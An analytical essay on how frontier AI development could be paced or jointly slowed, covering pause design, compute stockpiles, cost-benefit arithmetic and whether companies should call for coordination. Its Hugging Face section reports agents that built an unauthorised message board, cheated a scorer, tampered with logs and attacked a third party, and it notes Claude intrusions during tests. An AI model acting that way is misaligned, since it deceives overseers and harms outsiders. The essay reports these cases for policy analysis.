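How long a slowdown can last depends largely on who is bound by it. A company with a lead can slow down until the others catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Slowing down for longer than that is "dropping out of the race". The same is true of countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted alone, China would need about a year to catch up, so an American rule could sustain a halt for a year or so at most without the country falling behind. This is longer than the present gap between American and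 Chinese models because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones and would progress more slowly during a halt.

The trigger for pacing could be a date, an accident or a level of capability. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start now. They acknowledge that waiting is dangerous, because AI may have passed a more dangerous milestone by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

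People who fear that a stop would never end care most about the conditions for lifting it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology this useful. The risk of a slump surely depends on what the rule forbids. Companies that could still sell their existing models would keep much of their revenue, though investors who had paid for rapid progress might leave anyway.

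Someone also has to decide when development may continue. Carlsmith calls stopping all progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting", and thinks green-lighting is harder to organise between countries. An international body would have to judge whether a model was safe, and might not be able to do so unless member countries saw each other's algorithms.

The value of a slowdown depends on when the extra time comes as well as how much there is. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that pauses don't give the most time at the levels of capability where time matters most. The AI Futures Project says its own proposal to cap research compute at a constant share has a similar problem, because most of the extra time comes early, while the AIs are still fairly weak. That time would be worth more later, when smarter AIs could help with safety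 research.

Deciding which research to allow is hard because much of it improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project would set aside some compute for safety research and make companies publish nearly everything they did with it. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would fund the work alone but share the results with its rivals. But companies would keep their best secret methods out of the published work, which might make it less relevant to their real models.

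### Four hard cases

A company that trains a stronger model but doesn't release it keeps customers from misusing the model, but doesn't slow the development of AI. It may even speed development up if its own researchers use the model. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, a model they were using internally. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even a doubling would matter. Thieves could also take the model or the methods behind it. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, therefore wants global limits on development rather than deployment.

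If all companies stop large training runs while algorithms keep improving, they have paused those runs but not AI development. How much this slows capabilities depends on how long it lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in his group's model, pausing pretraining for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's delay therefore looks much smaller when measured as a slowdown than as a share of its lead. A ban lasting years should slow capabilities more, because some improvements need a large run. It would also leave a growing store of untried methods.

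A pause with a fixed end date is still a real pause if everyone stockpiles chips during it, but it ends badly, with a sudden jump in the compute available for training. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms each double every year. After a two-year pause, a developer could start a run with 16 times the effective compute of its last one. Without the pause, the same increase would have come in steps, and people could have learned from the models in between. The AI Futures Project calls such idle compute "dry tinder". Companies could stockpile training data too. Karnofsky's small steps would help, since the permitted size of a run could rise gradually after the end date. For agreements that might collapse early, Carlsmith mentions that countries could deliberately build data centres that are vulnerable to attack.

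The last case is a pacing rule that depends on a safety measure chosen by the developers. If they pick a test that their next model is sure to pass, the rule won't slow them down, and they are pacing in name only. An outsider could instead choose the test and set the failing score before seeing any results. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even this would be enough. He considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe, and must stop if it can't. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and the company would carry on much as before with their approval.

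Westover would rather start with cruder rules, such as a six-month wait before using a new model for AI research, or a cap on research compute. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Cruder rules are harder to bend, but they slow careful and careless companies alike. A compute cap does not let a company advance any further if it chooses a safer, less efficient way to build its models. With competent auditors, Amodei's approach would reward that choice. Until such auditors exist, Westover's seems the better place to start, provided somebody checks how companies use their compute.

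## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

Any of these rules would delay more capable AI, but the delay helps only if people use it well. Carlsmith's basic argument for delay is that making AI safe takes time, and that developers who don't have enough time at each stage to make sure their next systems are safe will eventually build one that destroys them and everyone else.

This argument assumes that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control AI, that researchers can do much of the missing safety work with existing models, and that they would spend the extra time doing it. If safety is already keeping up, the delay is unnecessary. If researchers can't do the work yet, or would do something else instead, a delay only postpones the danger.

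The short essay *We Should Slow Down* argues that very rapid change will strain an already fragile society and that people need time to adapt. This would be a reason to slow down even if every AI did exactly what its users wanted.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed figures come from the companies themselves. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. In the second quarter, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

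Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried to estimate how much real progress the eightfold figure represents, though others at METR disagree with his answer. The main difficulty is that coding is only part of research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time on other work, and each project still needs as much of that work as before. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. So if engineers are writing eight times as much, either the other work was a small part of the job or a lot of the new code is for things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic's examples of such things include exploratory tools and long-postponed tidying.

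Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in research, which is harder to automate than coding. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the model's idea 51 percent of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for its best model in April 2026.

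These were all moments when the human had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, as Anthropic reports in a footnote. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore avoid some detours but abandon many good ideas. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. But with only 129 cases, chance could easily shift either figure by eight points, and the judge was itself a Claude model. The test is decent evidence that models' research judgement is improving, but not that it matches a good researcher's.

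OpenAI measures how often its agents finish whole research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. But researchers changed which tasks they handed over during that time, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. Success also varies with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents managed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

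The best outside estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

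Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a smaller gain than the eightfold increase in the code its engineers write or the roughly fourfold increase in output its researchers estimate. Still, at that speed, models will improve as much during a year-long safety study as they used to in two years. Outsiders are also finding it harder to tell how much the models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

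### What happened at Hugging Face

Fast progress doesn't show that anyone is losing control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more direct evidence of that. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found when they investigated the attack.

OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, each agent in its own isolated environment. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents were posting there within hours, and they soon found a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to make their answers look honest, including by tampering with the logs. Some ended their runs early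 so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The goal they gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out how to fool the scorer.

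The most worrying part is that OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agents were talking to each other. They had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the company discovered this only after the attack, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

The agents were after a good score, and the incident doesn't show that they wanted power or to hurt anyone. The investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. The exercises were also unusually likely to provoke this behaviour, because they told agents to hack and METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Nobody can infer from this how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

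Readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had restricted the investigation too much. The investigators could study only one week, couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, and had no access to the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. They also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used a model that had played a small part in the incident, and it sometimes described the other agents' behaviour too favourably. Relying on AI readers will remain a problem after this incident, because if agents produce more text than people can read, people can oversee them only by trusting other AIs.

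Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online, so these cases look less sinister than OpenAI's. However, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an intrusion from January, which staff found only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

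The danger from this lack of oversight is probably small so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and based only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing.

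If the risk is low because the models are weak, it won't stay low as they improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The first premise therefore seems more likely true than not, although nobody has a common scale for comparing progress in safety and capabilities.

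### Why wait until now?

Amodei dismisses the idea of having paused in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. He writes that studying them to learn about the risks of advanced AI felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By comparison, he calls today's models an almost endless gold mine for this research.

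History partly supports him. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on AI safety had no general-purpose model to study, and mostly did theory and small experiments. A pause in 2023 would have delayed the models of 2026 without giving anyone longer to work with them, because their successors would presumably have followed just as quickly.

But some of the work that needs time doesn't need strong models. Governments could have used 2023 to write laws, train inspectors and work out how to check training runs. Anthropic's June essay says that the inspection systems for arms treaties took decades to build and that, with AI, "we don't have that long". Three more years would have helped with that work. Amodei's argument shows that a pause in 2023 would have done little for one kind of research, but not that a pause made little sense overall.

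One can also use his argument against slowing down now. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about today's, then today's may be too weak for them to learn much about those of 2028. The most serious problems may appear only in systems capable of hiding them. On this view, safety research needs stronger models, so slowing their development also slows the research.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives some support to each side. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI that is cleverer than they are. A score of 0 percent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 percent after 800 combined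 hours of work, with compute that cost about $18,000. This suggests that present models can quickly do useful safety research. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

The need for stronger models is a good objection to a halt lasting decades, but a weaker one to pacing, under which stronger models still arrive and researchers get longer with each one. Researchers also still have things to learn from the present models. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could hardly examine the main model. If Amodei is right that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, an extra year would at least double the time left to prevent it.

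### Would developers use the time for safety?

More time doesn't necessarily lead to more safety research. A company whose next model is delayed may have its staff work on products or prepare the model after that.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how one company slowed down when it had to. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training software. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Some experiments continued on Astra, its newest class of model, but until 6 August most of the computing power for them went to testing safety and security improvements.

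On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra fell by another 59 percent. But researchers found other uses for the chips, and the computing power for other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of Astra's reduction.

In July, OpenAI's staff worked on safety because they had to fix the problem before they could resume normal training. In August they were free to work on something else, and did. This is one company's account of a few weeks, and some of the work on other models may also have been useful for safety. Still, it suggests that a slowdown should come with rules about how the chips are used. OpenAI has its own reason to do the safety work, since it admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement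 safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend.

### What patients and the economy would lose

People who are ill now can't wait indefinitely for a cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths.

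A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, a 12-month delay would mean 60 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. On these assumptions, someone who thinks a year of safety work would lower the risk by several points should support the delay, and someone who puts the whole risk below 0.75 percent should oppose it.

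A year's delay would lead to far fewer than 60 million deaths, because AI won't prevent every death and drugs have to go through trials. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Where researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, finding others a year later would do patients little harm. But where a cure depends on an ability that only the next model has, patients would wait the full year.

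The economic losses from delay are harder to dismiss. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if faster AI would add even 1 percent to that, a year's delay would cost over $1 trillion. Amodei estimates that a hijacking of the internet might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so preventing one such attack wouldn't justify the delay, even if the attack were otherwise certain. Waiting is justified only if it helps prevent much worse disasters, which he thinks will become possible as capabilities grow.

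Supporters of a slowdown can reply that it would only delay most of the benefits, whereas a large enough catastrophe would end them for good. People could also keep using existing models. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities froze today, because most of the economy has barely begun to use these models. For example, a project using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in its first weeks, far faster than people could fix them.

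### When a careless rival catches up

In its June essay, Anthropic favours slowing down if it can be done effectively, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. A hypothetical example shows how to weigh that danger against the benefit of more safety work.

Suppose a careful developer is certain to build advanced AI first, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each 24 months of safety work halves the risk. A 12-month delay would then multiply the risk by the square root of one half, about 0.71, bringing it down to 7.1 percent. If a careless rival built advanced AI first, the risk would be 20 percent.

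If q is the chance that the delay lets the rival win, the overall risk with the delay is 7.1(1 − q) + 20q percent. This equals the original 10 percent when q is 2.9 divided by 12.9, or about 0.22. So the delay is worthwhile if it raises the rival's chance of winning by less than about 22 percentage points.

Much depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

| Time for safety work to halve the risk | Risk after a 12-month delay | Added chance of a rival's win at which the delay stops paying |
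|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.0% | 33 points |
| 24 months | 7.1% | 23 points |
| 48 months | 8.4% | 14 points |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether risk falls in this regular way at all.

On these numbers, a 12-month delay looks unwise for a company acting alone. Anthropic's rivals are so close that stopping for a year would probably reduce its chance of being first by much more than 23 points. Most of that chance would go to Google and OpenAI, however, so the case against delay is weaker if they are about as careful as Anthropic. A delay of a few weeks would shrink the lead only slightly, but it would also add little time for safety work.

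The developer can make a delay more worthwhile by publishing what it learns about safety. If the rival uses the results and its own risk falls in the same proportion, from 20 to 14.1 percent, the delay lowers the overall risk unless it adds more than about 41 points to the rival's chance of getting there first. It would be better if the rival slowed down too. If everyone waits for 12 months, nobody gets ahead and the careful developer's risk still falls by 2.9 points. The danger from a careless rival is therefore a strong argument against slowing down alone, but also an argument for slowing down together.

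Even a joint delay loses some of its value if developers stockpile chips and then jump ahead when it ends. In the example, if the jump cancelled half of a 12-month delay, the gain would be only six months, and the risk would fall to 8.4 percent instead of 7.1 percent. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that few chips would sit idle during a partial slowdown, but the chips would still be available for a big training run afterwards. Lifting the limits in small steps would avoid much of this loss, and so should Amodei's version of pacing, which never stops training altogether.

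### Losing a democratic lead

Some people are more afraid that a rival will succeed in building powerful AI than that it will be careless. An authoritarian state could build AI that works as intended and use it to watch and control its population or dominate other countries. More safety research wouldn't help prevent this. Amodei takes this fear seriously and wants a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice America's lead.

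The invented example can include this fear by counting a lasting dictatorship as a catastrophe. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's victory would end in either kind of catastrophe, the 12-month delay no longer reduces the overall risk once it raises the rival's chance of winning by about 7 points. Someone who holds this view can believe that AI is very dangerous and still oppose a long American slowdown without contradiction.

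That person could still support a delay shorter than the lead, since the democracies would still be ahead when it ended. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, which would allow some delay, and export controls on chips might lengthen the lead. A slowdown that included China could last longer without changing who is ahead, if each side could check that the other was complying.

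Being first also doesn't help a democracy that can't control what it has built. A swarm of agents that escaped from an American company would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from a foreign company, and the victim in July, Hugging Face, was a company OpenAI had no quarrel with. How much of the lead to use for safety depends on which danger is greater. The dangers are hard to compare because a government's intentions and a model's future behaviour are both largely guesswork.

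## The argument that a racing company should call for coordination

A joint slowdown would avoid most of the danger that a careless rival catches up, but somebody has to propose it. The case for a racing company doing so has five premises:

1. The company believes that the present pace of AI development carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. It justifies continuing by saying that its rivals would continue anyway.
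3. It therefore prefers a joint slowdown to the race.
4. A public call from the company makes a joint slowdown more likely.
5. The cost of making the call is small compared with the expected gain.

If all five are true, the company should publicly call for a joint slowdown, even while it is still racing.

Much of the argument rests on consistency. A company that builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would build it anyway has no reason to continue once they stop. If it would still want to continue, it must have had some other reason for building it.

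Most companies have more than one reason to build AI, though. Amodei writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. A slowdown that included China would address the worry about authoritarian powers, but patients would still wait longer for cures. So a company will prefer a joint slowdown only if it also thinks the extra safety is worth the wait. Amodei evidently does, since he has asked for slower progress.

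Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives another reason in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. He writes that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. A joint slowdown would weaken this argument, because other companies' AI would also improve more slowly. Some need for defence would remain, since criminals could still misuse models that people have already downloaded. Pachocki adds that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

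### Who has defended it

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers in the industry expect a catastrophe but think they might as well keep going, because others would continue even if they quit. He called this a collective action problem, meaning that the group would gain by stopping together but no member gains by stopping alone, and he wanted the rest of humanity to solve it. He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

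His colleague Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more concerned with how people talk. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe about the danger, "loudly and often". He argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they take a concern less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of it.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe made the moral version of the argument in 2023. They had met many people who privately thought progress should stop but publicly backed milder policies for fear of seeming extreme. They call this lying, because it predictably leads others to false beliefs. One reader objected that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for $15, so long as they don't hide their preference for $20. The objection seems right, and it suggests a reasonable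 standard for company heads, who may campaign for a modest law but should admit it if they would prefer a joint stop. Another reader suspected that many of the silent people disagreed with Leahy, and their silence is poor evidence that they secretly agreed.

Bagiński and Buteau address safety-minded staff who would prefer a ban on the most advanced AI to the current race. They argue that these employees should say so publicly, and could present themselves as willing to cooperate if enough others do and determined to win otherwise. They also want companies to promise not to punish employees for speaking.

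Some employees have gone further than their employers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger has stayed at the company and thinks it is trying its best.

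The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed, contains most of the premises of this argument. It warns that progress may outrun people's ability to control AI, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. But it asks the American government only to help develop the tools for a slowdown. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* goes further. It argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should be willing to sign the 2025 statement, since they have all said that they would slow down if they could, or wish they had more time. That statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. The essay calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief".

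### How a call could make a slowdown more likely

Officials hear AI companies warn of disaster and watch them build as fast as they can. Many will reasonably conclude that the companies don't believe their own warnings. A company can correct this impression by saying that it would rather everyone stopped, itself included, and that it keeps building only because others are free to. Officials would also learn that at least one company wouldn't fight a strict rule.

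There is a little evidence that officials listen to such appeals. Congressman Ted Lieu linked the employees' statement to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But incidents may persuade officials more than appeals. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent cheating and hacking by AI agents a "warning shot".

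A company that calls for coordination also tells its rivals that it would match their restraint. This matters in an assurance game. In the simple two-developer version, each developer wants to slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to. Suppose Google and Anthropic each think the other is 40 percent likely to slow down. Both race, although both would rather slow down together. If each then announces that it is willing to slow down, and the announcements raise both estimates to 60 percent, both will slow down.

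In a prisoner's dilemma, the same announcements would be cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Even a player who believed them would have no reason to act differently.

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that talk is not fully reliable in an assurance game either. A company that secretly plans to race still does better if its rival slows down (a payoff of 3 instead of 2 in the simple version), so, like a company that plans to slow down, it wants its rival to believe it will hold back. Listeners should therefore discount what they hear. In laboratory experiments on such games, Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) found that players nearly always reached the better outcome when both could announce their plans beforehand, but much less often when only one could.

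One company's call is therefore worth more if others answer it. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September appeal within the same weekend, according to *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on* (The Irish Times, 2026). They gave up nothing by doing so, and Martin thinks competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Council on Foreign Relations). But if these executives are in an assurance game, each now has somewhat better reason to think the others would join a slowdown.

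Finally, a call makes it safer for others to speak. Leahy and Gabe complain that when respected people hide their views, anyone who openly wants a stop looks like a crank. The July statement had 1,134 signatures at first, and about 250 more people have signed since. Some of them may only have heard of it later, but others may have waited to see who else signed. Of the first 1,134, 267 withheld their names even though senior executives had signed openly, so many employees evidently still thought speaking was risky.

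### What a small chance of success is worth

A call for coordination can be worth making even if it is unlikely to succeed. In the hypothetical case of a careful developer, a joint 12-month delay cut the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone from 10 percent to 7.1 percent. A call that made this delay one percentage point more likely would lower the overall risk by 0.029 percentage points, which would save about 2.3 million of the 8 billion people alive, on average. A year's delay could also cause up to about 60 million deaths by postponing cures, so making it one percentage point more likely would cause up to 600,000 deaths on average. Subtracting these deaths leaves about 1.7 million lives saved on average.

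The company risks very little by comparison. It might lose some investors, annoy officials who want to beat China, or embarrass its sales staff. A chief executive who went too far could be fired, but asking for a rule that binds every company is much less likely to provoke investors than closing the business.

The calculation depends on the invented risk figures and on the assumption that the call does no harm. Some critics discussed below reject that assumption, and others argue that the company does not mean what it says.

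### Is the company sincere?

The most common objection is that warnings from AI companies are advertising. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Anthropic published its June essay after its share filing, and Fudan University points out that the company released two new models five days after the essay. Altman had previously called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

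The timing is a good reason not to treat the company's statement as evidence of danger, but it doesn't suggest that the danger is unreal. Outsiders can examine the evidence for themselves, and Anthropic's motives for publishing its essay don't change the fact that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Advertising also doesn't explain why Coxon resigned. The argument is about what a company should do if it believes its warnings. If Anthropic doesn't believe them, the first premise is false in its case, and its critics should object to the deception instead of the call.

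Some people also suspect that the company wants a joint slowdown for commercial advantage. According to Fudan University, the analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market to protect its position, or to slow its competitors to give itself time to develop its own models. A company that is behind attracts similar suspicion. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in the same month he incorporated xAI, which then had to catch up with OpenAI.

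If these suspicions were enough to dismiss a call, they would rule out a call from any company, since a leader can be suspected of protecting its lead and a laggard of buying time. We can learn more from a proposal's terms than from the rank of the company making it. If every company has to stop improving its models on the same day, a three-month lead lasts as long as the rule does. If the rule instead caps every company at the leader's present level, a rival three months behind catches up in about three months, so a leader that proposes such a cap is offering to give up its lead.

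A cap could still favour the established companies if compliance were expensive. Researchers at Fudan University mention higher barriers for new entrants, and David Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper open models. The best answer is to apply the cap only above a measured level of capability that small developers are nowhere near. This wouldn't satisfy a company like Moonshot, which is close enough to the frontier to reach that level soon.

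### Should companies have a say in the pace?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the public shouldn't trust him to set the pace. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's work), common rules for developers in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks that all three would benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way.

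Karpf worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for an engineering job, and that one paid equally well by the company's backers isn't independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

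Yudkowsky and Soares also want to take the decision away from the companies. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a plan which fails if Altman or the head of Google refuses "is no plan at all". They doubt that Altman could shut OpenAI down even if he wanted to, because the company and Microsoft might replace him.

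These are strong objections to letting companies write the rules, but a company can ask for rules without writing them. It can tell officials what it knows, say that it wants limits on itself and its rivals, and leave the drafting to people with no stake in the result. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a good plan shouldn't need Altman's consent, a legislature will more easily pass a law that fewer rich companies oppose. Officials might also invite the company that asks first to help draft the rules. The company could reduce that danger by supporting limits that would hurt its own business, such as a longer waiting period than it has chosen for itself.

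### Could a call make things worse?

If a government hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over the world, it may decide to build that AI first. The same week Pachocki and Coxon gave their warnings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb is an ominous precedent, because it helped start the American bomb project.

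Governments can also respond with measures that have little to do with slowing down. Eight days after Anthropic's June essay, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Writers at Fudan University suggest, apparently with some irony, that Trump and his commerce secretary may have read the essay closely.

Even a small chance of a backlash matters. Suppose a call makes the 12-month joint delay one percentage point more likely, but might also provoke a government into racing faster, which would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 11 percent. A 2.9 percent chance of provoking that response would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a few points, so the case for a call depends heavily on how the company words it and whom it addresses.

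The best reply is that governments already know AI is powerful. America was restricting exports of advanced chips to China years before these appeals. Officials may not know that the builders can't reliably control what they build, which is a reason not to want a faster race. A company that fears a backlash should therefore talk about loss of control, which threatens whoever builds the AI, and should include China in its proposal. It should also stop telling the same officials that America must win. This reply is plausible but not conclusive, because Bessent had presumably heard the warnings about control too.

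A call could also come too early. If companies demand a stop and no disaster follows, people may ignore them when the danger is greater. A company that doesn't want a slowdown yet can avoid this risk by saying what it would prefer if others agreed, and under what conditions, instead of demanding that everyone stop this year.

### What if the company lobbies against its own request?

A call for coordination is easy to make, so it is weak evidence that a company will support coordination in practice. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". His example was OpenAI, which he said had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet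 require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

A company may have honest reasons to oppose a particular bill, which could be badly drafted or apply in only one state. But if it asks for regulation in general and opposes almost every actual regulation, officials can learn more from its lobbying than from its essays. Bores's objection shows that a company should do more than call for coordination, not that it should keep quiet.

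### From asking for tools to stopping

The least a worried company can do is ask for an option to pause. Over 1,200 people signed the July statement within about a day, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The request is still useful, since no one can keep a joint agreement without a way to check it. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also separates having the option from using it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the tools for doing so were poor.

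If a company asks only for tools, they may arrive too late, so someone who expects danger within two years needs to ask for more than preparation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar complaint about Amodei's earlier policy of starting with transparency laws and adding stricter rules later. He thought powerful AI was one or two years away, yet California had taken almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a fairly light transparency law.

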